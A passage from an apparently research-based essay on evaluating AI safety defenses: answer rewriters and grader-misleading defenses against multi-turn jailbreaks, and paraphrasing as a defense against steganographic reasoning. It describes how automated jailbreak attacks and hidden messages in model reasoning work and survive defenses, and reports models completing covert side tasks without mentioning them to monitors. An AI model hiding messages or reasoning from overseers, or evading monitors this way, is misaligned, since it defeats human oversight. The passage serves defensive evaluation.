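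*Aligner* has no placebo arm. Because Aligner learns from examples rather than instructions, a placebo would be a second model trained on rewordings that keep all the content. People could label whether each answer contains usable harmful detail instead of choosing between two refusals.

Later tests used real jailbreaks. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked GPT-4o over several messages and succeeded 80.4% of the time with Aligner in place, compared with 84.3% in a separate run without it. On Llama 3 70B, the rates were 79.6% with Aligner and 88.7% without it. Aligner stopped few of these attacks, even though the software grades the text after correction and so counts any harm Aligner removes in its favor.

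### How D-Judge misleads an attacker

Many multi-message attacks run automatically. One model writes the messages, and a grader scores each reply, for example from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance. In *X-Teaming*, an attack from Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o scores the replies. If the score falls, the attacker revises its message and tries again. The attack ends and counts as a success when a reply scores 5.

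D-Judge rewrites every reply before the attacker's grader sees it. Suppose the quiz assistant gives a fair hint, and D-Judge rewords it as if it gave the answer away. If the grader scores the reply 5, the attack stops with only a hint. If the grader scores it 4, the attacker bases its next message on progress it hasn't made.

Gong and colleagues, who presented D-Judge at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, used a grader's ratings to train a rewriting model. They generated several rewordings of each reply, used Llama Guard to rate how unsafe each one was, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to prefer the wording rated most unsafe. In one example, a neutral description of how people pirate files became a series of direct instructions, and Llama Guard's estimated probability that the text was unsafe rose from 47% to nearly 100%.

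The effect carried over to other graders. The rewriter raised GPT-4o's score on a five-point scale in 68% of cases and the StrongREJECT rubric score in 56%. So even a rubric that focuses on content doesn't protect a grader from a rewriter trained to mislead it.

Zhao, Peng and colleagues had already tried a related defense, ProAct, in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (2025). After the victim model refuses, ProAct sends a harmless fake answer that looks like a successful jailbreak. Gong and colleagues compared all three defenses in the same GPT-4o experiment as the prompt-side defenses. The table shows the ASR for each attack.

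| Attack | No defense | Aligner | ProAct | D-Judge, using GPT-4.1-mini | D-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 81.8% | 68.6% | 72.9% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Chain of Attack | 75.5% | 66.0% | 43.4% | 15.1% | 6.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 37.1% | 23.9% | 34.2% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 24.1% | 14.6% | 18.5% | 11.3% | 5.0% |
| X-Teaming | 73.0% | 63.2% | 43.0% | 18.2% | 17.0% |
| Average | 58.3% | 47.3% | 42.4% | 12.3% | 8.6% |

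No prompt-side defense brought the average below 44.6%. An ablation of D-Judge replaces the trained rewriter with GPT-4.1-mini, an ordinary chat model that follows written instructions. This version achieved 46 of the 50 points, so the result doesn't depend on one specially trained model.

### Grading the answer before the rewrite

D-Judge has to be graded on answers before they are rewritten, so Gong and colleagues score the victim model's original answer when the attack stops. If the attacker stops at the hint that sounded like a leak, the grader reads the original, plain hint and counts the attack as failed.

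This safeguard assumes that the rewritten answer is no more useful to the attacker than the original. If the rewriter adds a harmful detail or makes one more specific, the attacker receives it but the attack success rate (ASR) doesn't reflect it.

Scoring only the last answer can also miss harm from earlier in the conversation. Suppose the assistant leaks "Canberra" in its second reply, but the misled grader doesn't notice and the attacker continues until the fourth reply, which is harmless. The attack counts as a failure in the ASR, although anyone who reads the transcript can find the answer. Without the defense, the grader would probably have noticed the leak and ended the attack as a success. An evaluator can avoid this by grading every original reply and counting the attack as successful if any of them is harmful.

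Gong and colleagues state a general rule that ASR should be measured on answers before they are rewritten, but their reason applies only to defenses that mislead graders. If they also graded Aligner's answers before correction, its 47.3% does not reflect the harm that Aligner removed. Other designs may produce no unedited answer to grade. *Stream Aligner* (2025) corrects one sentence at a time, so if the victim model continues from the corrected text, the model's later sentences depend on the rewriter.

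Zhao and colleagues take ProAct's attack success rate from the attack programs' own reports of success. This rate is hard to interpret because ProAct tries to make those programs report false successes. If the rate relied only on the grader that ProAct misleads, a working defense would raise it. Zhao and colleagues instead found a large drop, which suggests that some further check separated real successes from false ones. The result depends on how good that check was.

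### Which grader decides that an attack succeeded

Gong and colleagues call their final test a "ground-truth success check" and apply it both with and without the defense. They don't name the grader or report any human labels for it. Their other choices suggest that it was GPT-4o, which would mean that the check relied on the model's grades of its own answers. They used GPT-4o with a five-point scale as the attacker's grader, and they modeled their evaluation on that of Zhang and colleagues, which uses GPT-4o to determine which attacks succeed.

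Such a check can be quite inexact. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o's verdicts matched the HarmBench classifier's 84.5% of the time and Llama Guard 3's 69.1%. Zhang and colleagues regraded the same attacks on GPT-4o with three sets of instructions and counted a success only if all three agreed. X-Teaming's attack success rate fell from 87.9% to 72.6%, and Foot-in-the-Door's fell from 86.8% to 17.6%. All three graders ran on GPT-4o, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

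The undefended rates in the D-Judge experiments also depend on the grader. When Gong and colleagues switched the attacker's grader from a five-point to a four-point scale, X-Teaming's undefended attack success rate fell from 73.0% to 51.6%. The new scale may have guided the attack less well, or it may also have changed what counted as a success.

If one model both guides the attack and checks the result, it also has more chances to err without a defense than with D-Judge. Suppose the model wrongly gives a top score to 1% of harmless replies, and an attack produces ten replies. Without a defense, the attack stops at the first wrong top score, so about 10% of attacks that should have failed count as successes (1 − 0.99¹⁰). With D-Judge, the final check reads only one original reply, so the model has one chance to make this mistake. The difference would make the defense look somewhat better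 than it is.

These errors are unlikely to explain the fall from 58.3% to 8.6%, but they could change its size. The simplest remedy is to have people label the original answers in both arms.

### How much depends on the stopping rule

D-Judge can work by ending an attack too early or by misdirecting its later messages. Gong and colleagues separated these effects by letting the X-Teaming attack continue after a top score.

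| Condition under X-Teaming | ASR |
|---|---|
| No defense | 73.0% |
| D-Judge, attacker stops at a top score | 17.0% |
| D-Judge, attacker keeps going | 30.8% |
| Reversed rewriter, which makes replies look less harmful | 34.8% |

The full fall is 56 points (73.0 − 17.0), compared with 42 points (73.0 − 30.8) when the attacker keeps going. About 14 of the 56 points, or a quarter, therefore depend on the attacker accepting a false success, and an attacker could remove this part of the protection by changing one setting. With 159 requests per run, the 95% margin on those 14 points is roughly ±9 if the runs are independent.

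The 73.0% for the undefended model appears to come from the ordinary attack, so a fairer comparison would let that attack continue after a top score too. The 30.8% may also be too low, because runs that continue after a top score are more likely to contain an earlier harmful reply that the final check does not cover.

The reversed rewriter helps explain the other 42 points. It lowers scores, so it is unlikely to end an attack with a false success, yet the ASR still fell by 38 points. The difference between 30.8% and 34.8% could easily be due to chance. Once early stopping no longer helps, misleading feedback seems to disrupt the attack about equally whether it raises or lowers scores.

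Plain rewording might have the same effect. A placebo rewriter, told to change the wording without making answers look more or less harmful, would still add noise to the attacker's scores. If the ASR with a placebo also fell to about 35%, most of the gain would come from unstable feedback, and an operator could get it without making answers sound dangerous. If the ASR stayed near 73%, it would clearly matter whether the rewording made answers look more or less harmful.

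### Attackers who change their grader or prepare elsewhere

Telling the attacker's grader that replies might be rewritten, and asking it to be stricter, made little difference. Gong and colleagues found an ASR of 72.2% without the defense and 17.0% with it. Changing the grader itself did more. All of these runs used the four-point scale:

| Attacker's grader | No defense | D-Judge |
|---|---|---|
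| GPT-4o | 51.6% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.8% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.2% | 34.8% |

With GPT-5.4 as the grader, the attack kept more than half of its original success rate. D-Judge may protect less as attackers adopt better graders, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

An attacker could also match style the way the evaluator does, by paraphrasing every reply into neutral prose before grading it. Gong and colleagues didn't test this. Paraphrasing would take the attacker one extra model call per reply and might remove much of the misleading wording.

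They do acknowledge a more basic limit. D-Judge is unlikely to stop attacks already perfected on another system, because the attacker doesn't need feedback from the defended model. If that model complies, the rewriter passes on the harmful content, perhaps in more direct language. The rewriting may also fail to mislead a person who reads the replies.

D-Judge therefore makes automated searches less effective, but another defense has to stop the harmful answer. On Llama 3 8B, Gong and colleagues combined it with Circuit Breakers, a method that changes the model's internal processing to interrupt harmful output. The attack success rate across the five attacks averaged 45.6% with no defense, 17.0% with Circuit Breakers, 10.7% with D-Judge and 3.0% with both. An evaluator should also take attacks that succeeded on an undefended system and replay them against each version, because D-Judge may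 add no protection against those attacks.

### Whether the rewrites keep their meaning

D-Judge's automatic gate accepts a rewrite only if a smaller model classifies the original and the rewrite as implying each other. If a rewrite fails, the system tries again, up to five times. To check the gate, Gong and colleagues asked annotators whether each of 100 rewrites from the training data gave the same amount of actionable information as the original. Half of the rewrites were worded to look more harmful and half to look less harmful.

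The gate's precision was 90%, its recall 72% and its accuracy 73%. Those percentages imply the following counts:

| | People found the same information | People found a change |
|---|---|---|
| Gate accepted | 54 | 6 |
| Gate rejected | 21 | 19 |

The gate reduced the share of changed rewrites from 25% to 10%, but it discarded 21 good rewrites along with 19 bad ones. A simpler check based on numerical text similarity accepted 60 rewrites, of which 7 were bad (88.3% precision), compared with 6 of 60 for the gate. A difference of one rewrite is too small to show that the gate's logical check is better.

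The rewriter usually preserves actionable information, but it changed that information in six of the 60 accepted rewrites, an error rate of 10%. With so few rewrites, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 20%. If errors are independent, a 10% rate means that a conversation with four rewritten replies has about a one in three chance of including at least one changed reply (1 − 0.9⁴). The published figures don't show whether the six changed rewrites gained or lost information. Losing information could hurt an honest user. Added information could help an attacker, and grading done before the rewrite would miss it.

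Changed content probably can't explain the whole fall in ASR. Even if each attack involved ten rewritten replies and a single changed reply always ruined it, about 35% of attacks would have no changed replies. The average ASR would then fall from 58.3% to about 20%, still more than twice the measured 8.6%. But under the same extreme assumption, a change rate at the upper end of the plausible range could explain the full fall, so a larger human check would be worthwhile.

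The sample should also come from real use. The annotators read rewrites that Gong and colleagues had generated as training data, not replies that the finished rewriter produced during attacks. Training rewarded the finished model for text that looked as harmful as possible, which may have led it toward rewrites that slip past the gate. People should also check whether rewriting changes how certain a statement is. Changing "This may damage the engine" to "This damages the engine" could keep the same actionable information while changing the claim.

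### The cost to ordinary users

As noted earlier, MT-Bench rates the two answer rewriters almost equally, while IFEval separates them sharply. Gong and colleagues, who ran both tests on answers from GPT-4, also report more detailed scores:

| Measure | No rewriting | Aligner | D-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench average, out of 10 | 8.99 | 8.21 | 8.34 |
| MT-Bench, writing | 9.65 | 8.45 | 8.25 |
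| MT-Bench, humanities | 9.95 | 9.70 | 8.65 |
| MT-Bench, mathematics | 6.80 | 6.45 | 6.80 |
| MT-Bench, extracting information | 9.38 | 7.40 | 8.95 |
| IFEval, strict | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| IFEval, loose | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.79 |

D-Judge and Aligner seem to damage answers in different ways, judging by their MT-Bench scores in each category. D-Judge's scores fell most in writing and humanities, where style matters a lot, and did not fall in mathematics. Aligner's fell most in extracting information, where an answer has to contain particular items. Each category has only ten questions, so these figures are rough.

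Gong and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench may score D-Judge too low because they trained it to change how model graders respond. That is plausible, but readers may also dislike D-Judge's style, and only human evaluation can settle whether they do. Aligner did little better on the loose version of IFEval, which allows an added opening or closing line, than on the strict version, so such additions explain few of its failures.

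*Aligner* reports a more favorable result on the same benchmark, MT-Bench. When the 7-billion-parameter version corrected GPT-4's answers, the corrections had a net preference of 5% over the originals, which amounts to four of the 80 questions. *Aligner* compared the corrected answers directly with the originals, while the later test scored answers out of 10. The different scoring methods, model versions or settings could explain the conflict, and a difference of four questions could easily be chance.

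ProAct had no measurable effect on IFEval scores. Zhao and colleagues designed it to act only after a refusal, and models seldom refuse IFEval's harmless instructions, so any harm could hardly have shown up there. The people most at risk are those whose harmless questions the victim model wrongly refuses, because they would get a convincing fake answer instead of a refusal. An evaluation should therefore include harmless questions that sound dangerous. For D-Judge, it should also include questions where caution matters, such as how much of a medicine to take, and people should check that the rewritten answers keep the warnings.

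## Testing paraphrase as a defense against hidden messages

Text steganography hides a message in ordinary text, as when the quiz assistant records a player's level in its opening words. Evaluators can test a defense against it more strictly than a defense against jailbreaks, because they can plant a message and measure how much of it survives.

### Counting the bits that survive

Later work builds on a design by Roger and Greenblatt. An encoder answers a question and hides a random string of bits in the answer. A paraphraser, GPT-3.5 Turbo, rewrites the answer, and a decoder with access to the encoder's method tries to recover the string. A grader scores the answer before and after the rewrite to check that the answer is still useful.

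The researchers built the strongest encoders they could, many of them on GPT-4, and measured how much hidden information got past the paraphraser. They didn't look for a model that hides messages by itself. If a real model can't do better than these encoders, the result is an upper limit on how much it could get past the paraphraser. That limit may be too high, because some of the encoders ran calculations that a model might not manage, or too low, because a future model could find methods that no person has thought of.

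Roger and Greenblatt left out encoders that exploit one paraphraser's quirks, because a developer would finish training the main model before training a paraphraser to clean up its text. Jailbreak tests have the opposite order, since an attacker can study a defense and adapt to it. Roger and Greenblatt's results therefore may not hold if a developer keeps training the main model with the paraphraser in place, because the model could then adapt to the paraphraser.

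To count the surviving information, let n be the length of the message in bits and f the share of messages that the decoder recovers perfectly. The capacity, or average information that gets through per answer, is

C = n − f × log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) × log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

If the decoder always succeeds, the capacity C equals n, the number of bits in the message. If it does no better than guessing, its success rate f is 1/2ⁿ and C is zero. For a four-bit message, a decoder that is right half the time gives a capacity of about 1.05 bits. The formula treats a partly correct message as a complete loss, so it underestimates capacity, but two other estimates gave similar results.

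Paraphrasing almost always reduced the capacity for hidden messages to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the encoders that did the most damage to their own answers got more than 1 bit through. The 3-bit figure depends on the developer also penalizing answers that look abnormal. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated how suspicious each answer looked, and one encoder designed with that check in mind still passed an average of 2 bits without a penalty.

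An average can hide rare but complete leaks. If a decoder recovers a 30-bit message perfectly from one answer in 20 and learns nothing from the rest, the capacity is only 1.2 bits per answer. An evaluator worried about leaking even one password should report the fraction of answers decoded, f, as well as the capacity, C. For long reasoning, the number of hidden bits in each stretch matters more than the total. Roger and Greenblatt propose paraphrasing at several points, so that each stretch can pass only a few hidden bits to the next.

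### Where the grader's taste returns

A program counts the bits, so the grader's taste can't affect that number, but it can affect the usefulness score. That score is how often GPT-4 preferred the tested answer to one from an older OpenAI model. On a set of mathematics questions, GPT-4 rated how good the working looked and ignored whether the final answer was right, because a paraphraser can preserve a final answer too easily.

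On these questions, paraphrasing lowered performance only slightly. On AlpacaEval's open-ended instructions, it lowered scores by 8% for both GPT-4's and GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers. GPT-4's bias toward its own text might explain the drop for GPT-4's answers, but not for GPT-3.5 Turbo's, because GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote both versions. The paraphrases may have lost content, or GPT-4 may have scored them lower only because of their style. Human ratings or a placebo rewrite by another model would help distinguish these explanations.

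A paraphraser can also raise the score by improving the reasoning. Suppose it removes the quiz assistant's hidden note about the player's level but corrects a mistake in the visible working. The score stays the same, and the evaluator may conclude that the hidden note never mattered. Even an exact-match rule can't prevent this, because the correction improved the answer.

Roger and Greenblatt checked for an extreme version of the problem, in which the paraphraser ignores the original and solves the question itself. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write new working to go with GPT-4's final answers, both with and without seeing those answers first. Its paraphrases of GPT-4's working scored higher than both kinds of new working and kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage. This suggests that the paraphraser was using the original reasoning, though the scores reflect only GPT-4's preferences.

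### Training on paraphrased reasoning

Counting bits requires a known message, so evaluators need a different test to find out whether a model already relies on hidden content. Roger (2025) introduced one in *Do Reasoning Models Use Their Scratchpad Like We Do?* It compares two copies of a base model, which is the model before it was trained to reason at length.

1. Collect written reasoning from the trained model.
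2. Have another model paraphrase it.
3. Train one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases.
4. Give both copies the same new problems and compare their scores.

If the model was storing useful results in its choice of words, the copy that learned from paraphrases should do worse than the other copy. Both copies write their own reasoning during the test, and nobody paraphrases it.

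Paraphrasing a model's reasoning while it works would be simpler, but the interruption itself can reduce accuracy. In an exploratory experiment, Roger asked the model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks and changed nothing else. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell by 7%. Without that control, a researcher might have attributed the drop to lost hidden content.

The main test used 10,000 correct solutions from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two copies had very similar scores on 1,500 MATH questions, graded by exact match. A copy that learned to answer without reasoning did poorly, as did one that counted from 1 to 3,000 before answering, so the gain from reasoning came from its content and not just from the extra text.

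Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports the same test on a newer model, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview repeats the test two months later.

| Model | Solutions used | Paraphraser | Test questions | Difference between copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10,000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MATH | Very close |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11,000 | Claude Sonnet 4 | AIME 2025 | "Very similar" |
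| Claude Mythos Preview | 9,000 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Internal mathematics benchmark | "Very similar" |

In both system cards, Anthropic concludes that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses in its mathematical reasoning. All three tests used reasoning from versions before the final model, but Anthropic argues that hidden reasoning would emerge gradually and that most of the relevant training had already happened.

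To estimate how much hidden reasoning such a small difference could conceal, Roger assumed in replies to readers that the paraphraser had broken at least a fifth of any hidden link between wording and answer. Hidden reasoning would then contribute at most five times the measured gap, or about 7 points (which implies a gap of about 1.4 points), compared with more than 50 points for reasoning as a whole.

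That estimate leaves out sampling error. Roger puts the standard error of each score at about 1 point, so if the errors are independent, the gap has a 95% margin of nearly 3 points. The gap could then be as large as about 4 points, and multiplying by five gives a limit of more than 20 points instead of 7. Using the same questions for both copies probably narrows the margin, but the 7-point limit is still too low. The one-fifth figure is also a guess, and the whole calculation depends on it.

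### What no difference can mean

The two copies may score the same because the model never used hidden content, or because the paraphraser failed to remove it. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues make this objection in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. They tested the paraphraser by planting six known signals, one at a time, in summaries of loan applications. Each signal revealed the correct decision, accept or reject, and a trained decoder read all six perfectly in the original summaries.

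They tried two sets of instructions for the paraphraser. The milder one, adapted from Roger's, removed only one of the six signals. For the other five, the decoder was still right 84% to 100% of the time. With a more aggressive version, which told the paraphraser to disrupt every possible hidden signal, the decoder's accuracy ranged from 38% to 100%.

A decoder that guesses between two equally common decisions would be right half the time, so an accuracy of 38% does not mean the paraphraser removed the whole message. Anyone who noticed the pattern could reverse the decoder's choices and be right 62% of the time. By Roger and Greenblatt's formula, about 0.04 bits survive at 38%, 0.37 bits at 84% and none at 50%. An evaluator should therefore convert accuracies into bits before ranking paraphrasers.

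This experiment shows that an evaluator can't assume that a paraphraser works. It doesn't show that the paraphraser failed in Anthropic's tests, because it used a smaller Qwen model, a different kind of text and signals that the experimenters chose, and it didn't include the step of training two copies. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found hidden content that survives ordinary paraphrase in text from four recent models.

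The test can also miss a hidden scheme if the base model doesn't learn it from about 10,000 examples. Neither copy would then use the scheme, so their scores would match. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the scores of the copy trained on the originals with those of the model that wrote them. The gap was small for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which makes this explanation less likely in that case.

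The test questions may also be too few or of the wrong kind. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and although Anthropic sampled 16 answers to each, chance could still hide a gap of a few points. All three tests covered mathematics, and solving those problems may not require the information that a model would hide.

Anwar and colleagues show that the subject can matter. They put reasoning into a simple cipher that scrambled words but left numbers readable. A model without the key could still use the text to solve problems, so the text seemed to hide nothing. But the model did much worse when asked whether the text mentioned being under evaluation. Similar scores on mathematics are therefore weak evidence about what a model might conceal when it writes about its supervisors.

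### What a difference can mean

If the copy that learned from paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have removed hidden content, but it may also have damaged the visible reasoning. In the loan experiment, the aggressive instructions degraded the content of 12% to 24% of summaries, depending on the signal. One paraphrase relabeled annual expenses as monthly without changing the figure, which made them 12 times too high.

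The same base model that wrote the paraphrases also made those judgments, so it might miss its own mistakes or judge fluent text too generously. Anwar and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't rely on those judgments. They paraphrased 2,000 summaries with no planted signal and counted how often a model reached the correct loan decision. Overall accuracy fell from 69% to 66%. Correct rejections fell more, from 67% to 59%, while correct acceptances rose from 71% to 74%. Vague paraphrases had left out some of the bad news about applicants' finances.

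The paraphrases of Claude's reasoning contain errors too. In one of Roger's published examples, the model correctly calculates −2 and then decides to double-check it. In the paraphrase, it calls the answer wrong before checking it. Since the two copies scored about the same, such errors can't have done much net harm, but in another experiment they could create a score gap that looks like evidence of hidden reasoning.

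Changes in style can have the same effect. A base model may find an unusual style harder to learn, so Roger told the paraphraser to use common formatting. When a paraphrase was more than 25% longer or shorter than the original solution, he removed both. A second version of the test paraphrased the reasoning in separate chunks and didn't use this length filter. Its slightly worse results could have come from the chunking, the differences in length or more thorough removal of hidden content.

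### Three controls

A planted signal would show whether the test can detect hidden content. The test must measure how many bits a decoder recovers both before and after the paraphrase. A quicker version that measures only afterward can't show that paraphrasing worked, because the decoder might have failed on the original text too. Zhou and May ran this check, and their decoder recovered at least 95.5% of messages before paraphrasing.

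The full version runs the entire test on a model known to use hidden reasoning. Roger and Greenblatt have already built a suitable one by training GPT-3.5 Turbo to store an intermediate result in its choice of opening sentence and use it to give political answers that matched the user's views. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 54% for a model that answered directly. A model that chose its opening at random did no better than the direct one, so the gain came from the stored information rather than the extra sentence.

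With a planted scheme like this, the score of the copy that learns from paraphrases should fall from about 80% toward 54%. If it stays at 80%, the test can't detect that kind of signal, so a null result on a real model isn't evidence that the signal is absent. The evaluator can also plant the signal in only some of the training examples to find the smallest amount that produces a measurable gap. No set of planted signals covers every method a model might use, so even when the test passes this control, a null result only rules out signals like the planted ones.

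Testing a second paraphraser, from another developer, would show whether the result depends on which model does the paraphrasing. Anthropic used Claude models to paraphrase Claude's reasoning in all three tests. A related model might recognize a hidden pattern, or reproduce it because it tends to write the same way. Anwar and colleagues found some indirect evidence for this concern: models based on GPT-4.1 extracted more from the coded reasoning of a specially trained GPT-4.1 than GPT-5 models did. They note that stricter safety training in the newer models could also explain the difference. Roger doubts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could preserve a newer model's hidden reasoning, but agrees that other paraphrasers would be worth testing.

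The paraphraser's instructions matter as well as the model. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed the instructions so that the paraphraser copied long passages less often. The earlier paraphrases may therefore have kept more of the original wording, which makes the first null result somewhat weaker evidence than the second.

The third control is a meaning-preserving placebo. As with prompt paraphrasing, the usual kind would be identical to the defense, so the evaluator can instead paraphrase reasoning with nothing hidden in it, such as solutions that people wrote. The evaluator then trains one more copy on the originals and another on the paraphrases. Any drop from the first copy to the second must come from lost content or changed style. People should also compare samples of originals and paraphrases, for both the model's reasoning and the human-written solutions, to check that the paraphraser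 treats them alike.

In an invented example, paraphrasing lowers the score from 80% to 75% for the suspect model's reasoning and from 78% to 74% for the human solutions. The ordinary effects of paraphrasing probably account for 4 of the 5 points lost on the model's reasoning, and hidden content might explain the remaining point. With 1,500 questions and independent errors, the margin of error on that point is about ±4 points, so the evaluator would need many more questions before drawing a conclusion.

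The controls change how to read each result:

| Drop for the suspect reasoning | Planted signal | Drop for the clean reasoning | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Removed | None | The model probably doesn't rely on signals like the planted one for this task |
| None | Survives | Any | The test can't rule out hidden content |
| Large | Removed | Equally large | Lost content or changed style can explain the drop |
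| Large | Removed | Small or none | Hidden content is a serious possibility |

### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't need a paraphraser. They give the same reasoning to the suspect model and to a trusted model that doesn't know any hidden scheme, and measure how much it improves each model's answers. The steganographic gap is the difference:

gap = improvement for the suspect model − improvement for the trusted model.

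In one experiment, researchers trained models to follow a series of coin flips using code words. The reasoning raised the suspect model's accuracy by 52 points and that of another model, which knew only some of the code words, by 37 points. The 15-point gap was 29% of the suspect model's gain.

Several factors can distort this measure. A trusted model may gain less because it is less capable, so Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several. A weaker model may also gain more because it had more room to improve, which produced negative gaps in one experiment. The suspect model could answer badly on purpose to hide its advantage. The gap can also be near zero if the evaluator asks the wrong question, as the cipher experiment showed.

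A paraphraser can close the gap between the suspect and trusted models' scores by destroying the hidden information, which lowers the suspect model's score, or by stating it openly, which raises the trusted model's score. The size of the gap in bits doesn't distinguish the two, but a supervisor would much rather have the information stated openly. Anwar and colleagues trained a small paraphraser to do this on the coin task, and it nearly eliminated the gap without reducing the suspect model's accuracy.

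### What the reasoning leaves out

A paraphrase can't restore information that a model never wrote down. Opus 4.6 passed the paraphrase test, but its reasoning still often left out what a supervisor would most want to read. In another test, Anthropic told the model to complete a harmful side task without looking suspicious to a monitor. Its reasoning mentioned the side task in 26% of runs, down from 74% for Opus 4.5.

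Anthropic makes the same distinction for Mythos Preview, noting that the model probably doesn't encode its reasoning but may still leave out information a monitor needs. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning and completing covert side tasks undetected. It took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.
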